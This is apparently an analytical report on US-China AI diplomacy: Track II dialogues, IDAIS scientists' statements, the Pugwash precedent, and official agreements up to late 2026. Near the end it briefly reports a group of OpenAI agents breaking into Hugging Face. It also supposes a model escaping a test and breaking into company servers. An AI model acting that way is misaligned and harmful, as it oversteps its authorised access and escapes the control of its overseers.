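In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue differ in how much credit they claim. Kahl said the teams had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the presidents had since endorsed the principle. He implied a connection but did not quite say that the dialogue had caused the presidents' agreement. Forrest went further at the same event, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

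The dates support Kahl's account better than Forrest's. Brookings staff wrote in spring 2024, more than six months before Lima, that the teams already shared this view. The glossary came out after that, so it cannot be the source of the principle, though it might still have helped officials discuss the idea.

AI Safety in China offers another explanation, crediting the official talks that the two governments held in Geneva in May 2024. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so a joint statement depended on China becoming willing to say the same. Fu Ying and her colleagues could have helped bring that about, but no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it.

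The dialogue probably contributed somewhat to the Lima agreement. The claim is uncertain, but it concerns a specific agreement and has a dated record behind it, which is more than Zhang offered for IDAIS. The IDAIS statements are unlikely to have produced the Lima agreement, because the Beijing red lines cover AI systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction and not who should decide to launch them.

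### Generals, investors and too few AI experts

American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official Geneva talks. The meeting seems to belong to a different series, which took up AI in about 2018. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American team met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards. IDAIS has no known comparable arrangement with the US government.

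The group tried to move from general principles to procedures. In one exercise, an invented country's AI-enabled weapon killed a pilot from another. The participants concluded that neither side would believe it was an accident unless the militaries had agreed on testing standards and investigations in advance. They were drafting such standards in Thailand. The discussions could be tense, and one former official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that 75% safety would be enough.

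An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit without Track II dialogues. Former officials had made their old colleagues comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant was defending a project that had taken years of work. ChatGPT had also made AI hard for any government to ignore by then, and both countries had adopted the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit.

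The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth meeting was in Beijing in October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American delegation of eight. Three of them worked in investment or insurance, and the others included a consultant and a technology lobbyist. The 16 Chinese delegates included Xiao Qian, leaders of trade associations and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits. None of the 24 delegates signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

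Even so, some of the policy experts' requests closely resemble the scientists'. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) sets out an agreement in which the delegates ask both governments to promote red lines for AI and to discuss "loss of control" with leading laboratories and safety experts. The delegates also recommend that neither country attack the other's AI data centres. The idea of red lines may have reached them through the IDAIS scientists, who had published their own 19 months earlier. But the agreement does not mention IDAIS, and one of the Chinese delegates, Liang Zheng, had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines only a month before.

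The agreement is also a counterexample to Edelman's point about deniability, because the National Committee published the text with the names of everyone on both delegations. People with useful contacts will evidently sometimes put their names to a joint document. It may help that most of the text is about trade, chips and telecommunications, which governments have long negotiated over.

IDAIS has too few people with access to the US government, while critics of the policy-expert dialogues say those have too few people who understand AI. Xu and Sun, in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, found that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They warned that such groups would concentrate on geopolitics and miss technical questions. Sun Chenghao is a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre that co-runs the Brookings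 dialogue, so he has some inside knowledge of these talks.

Xu and Sun wanted scientists for their expertise rather than their fame. They expected academics to work on testing methods and safety benchmarks, and not to discuss existential risk "with an alarmist attitude". Inviting the Oxford signatories to IDAIS could not have met that wish, because they had warned of existential risk in their first statement. The National Committee's delegates also asked for more technical experts, but on official government delegations.

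### Pugwash as a precedent

The Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons brought together eminent scientists and people close to power, and they have a long enough history to show some results. They grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Eleven people signed it, and ten of them held a Nobel Prize or later won one. The first conference was held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 participants.

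Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project, and his colleagues invited Western scientists as individuals, often through personal acquaintance. The Soviet Academy of Sciences selected the Soviet participants, and the Communist Party leadership had to approve them. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the early Soviet delegations, was one of the academy's top administrators. Western critics could fairly doubt that he spoke for himself, but he could report to decision-makers in Moscow, which most American physicists could not do in Washington.

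Some Western participants also had good access to policymakers. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before joining President Kennedy's White House. But this access depended on who was in power, and the Johnson administration later avoided the conferences.

The source of the conferences' funding damaged their reputation early on. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in Pugwash, paid for the first meeting and let the scientists use his house there. He publicly attacked American foreign policy, befriended Soviet leaders, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. His sponsorship made it easy for opponents to call the conferences a Soviet front, and the organisers looked for other donors. In 1961, staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile analysis of the conferences. Eaton's views would have mattered less if he had only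 attended, since the scientists could have disagreed with him, but his funding let critics suspect that he had bought their agreement.

The scientists' influence is easiest to trace in the talks on banning nuclear tests, where a distinctive, clearly dated proposal reached a head of government within months. At a conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions without foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept a few of these "black boxes". But the 1963 treaty did not use them, because the two sides still disagreed about inspections and left underground tests out of the ban.

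Missile defence took longer. Jack Ruina, who had recently led the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued at a 1964 conference that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. Soviet participants were sceptical at first. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Scientists helped change Soviet opinion, but so did American officials, and the cost of the systems gave both governments a reason to stop.

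The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made one of the fullest cases for these scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argued that outsiders had few ways into the Soviet system, but that an idea could become policy quickly once it reached the top. In the United States, scientists could easily find an official to listen, but getting a policy through so many competing institutions was much harder. If China resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, Xue or Fu may do more for a proposal than a larger number of well-connected Americans.

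Other historians put more weight on leaders, budgets and crises such as the confrontation over Cuba in 1962. Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for their efforts to reduce nuclear danger, but the prize doesn't show how much those efforts achieved. The Pugwash scientists met repeatedly for years and often worked out technical proposals in private, while the IDAIS group publishes a new statement, usually on a new subject, after a few days together.

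### Official talks since 2024

The Geneva talks of May 2024 show the risk of choosing people only for their official positions. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that the talks produced no joint statement or decisions. Hass later called them "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand.

Accounts differ on who attended the U.S.-China talks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society's analysts thought technical expertise was badly lacking and blamed both governments' reliance on general diplomatic channels. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists diplomats and officials from China's science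 and industry ministries and its internet regulator. China's delegation was therefore broader than the Carnegie account suggests, though its science ministry officials may not have known how to test an AI model.

The two governments held no more formal talks on AI for two years, then agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments confirmed that they would create a channel for such incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety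 channel*, 2026).

Bessent announced another agreement in November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

The table compares these steps with earlier proposals by scientists and policy experts. It also gives another likely reason for each.

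| Official step | Similar request by IDAIS | Similar idea from policy experts | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: human control of nuclear use | None | Brookings–Tsinghua teams, by spring 2024 | Existing US policy; the Geneva talks |
| May 2026: talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | London, April 2026 | Brookings staff, 2024; Xiao Qian, May 2026 | New models' hacking abilities |
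| September 2026: channel for AI incidents | Venice, September 2024 | Thailand group, 2024; Xiao Qian, May 2026 | An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
| November 2026: human involvement in major military operations | None | Brookings–Tsinghua teams, by spring 2024 | Extension of the 2024 agreement |

The London statement may have had little influence on Bessent. The scientists warned about non-state actors less than four weeks before Trump and Xi met, and Bessent then described almost the same danger, but both may have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed security experts that spring. The Chinese think tank that cited Bengio's report also cited Mythos. Brookings staff had suggested talks about AI-enabled cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens two years earlier. Bessent had also attacked the Sanders panel only about two weeks before the summit, so Yao's signature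 was unlikely to win him over.

The Venice statement matches the incident channel even less closely. Its signatories wanted a broader agreement, but the governments took up only incident reporting, which is also a standard tool for preventing accidental wars. Both governments also had a new reason to want such a channel because, as Lim and Kok recount, a group of 700 OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

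The policy experts have a match in every row and the scientists in only two. This is partly because people who discuss military AI are more likely to anticipate agreements on military AI. A match also does not show whether officials were listening. Still, the matches suggest that the policy experts were working on problems the governments were ready to address, while the scientists' main concern until London, loss of control, has yet to produce an agreement.

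### Whether officials still need the statements

No serving American or Chinese official is known to have publicly credited an IDAIS statement for any of these steps. In a November speech, Bessent attributed the new dialogue to shared risks and the danger of misunderstanding (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Even a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, Fu's centre, cited warnings from the heads of AI laboratories, including Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, rather than IDAIS statements as signs that the two countries agree on AI safety. Officials rarely explain where their ideas came from, so some may have used the statements without saying so.

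Official talks remove one reason for scientists to meet. In October 2025, the National Committee's delegates said Track II was often the only place where the two countries could discuss these subjects seriously. A year later, the two governments had their own channel for private messages, so a public appeal for them to start talking now has little purpose.

The channel is still narrow. Asia Society's analysts expected it to begin with cyber and biological misuse and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Scientists who want the same thresholds for all countries, as the London signatories do, will have to keep arguing for them in public, because the American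 side is unlikely to raise the issue.

Governments will probably need technical help more than famous names. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the incident channel would require contact points, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a model that escapes from a test and breaks into one company's servers counts as a national security incident. An engineer who has investigated such a case would be more useful for this than a laureate without that experience.

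Asia Society's analysts see a related problem inside both governments, where the same people rarely have both authority and the ability to evaluate advanced models. The main US government centre for testing AI models cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An expert who has worked at a leading developer can therefore lose the trust of the officials who most need advice.

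Lim and Kok point out that companies are also missing from the official arrangements, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. Policy-expert dialogues may be better placed to include them. Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute was one of Xiao's guests when she discussed the value of Track II talks on a podcast in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026).
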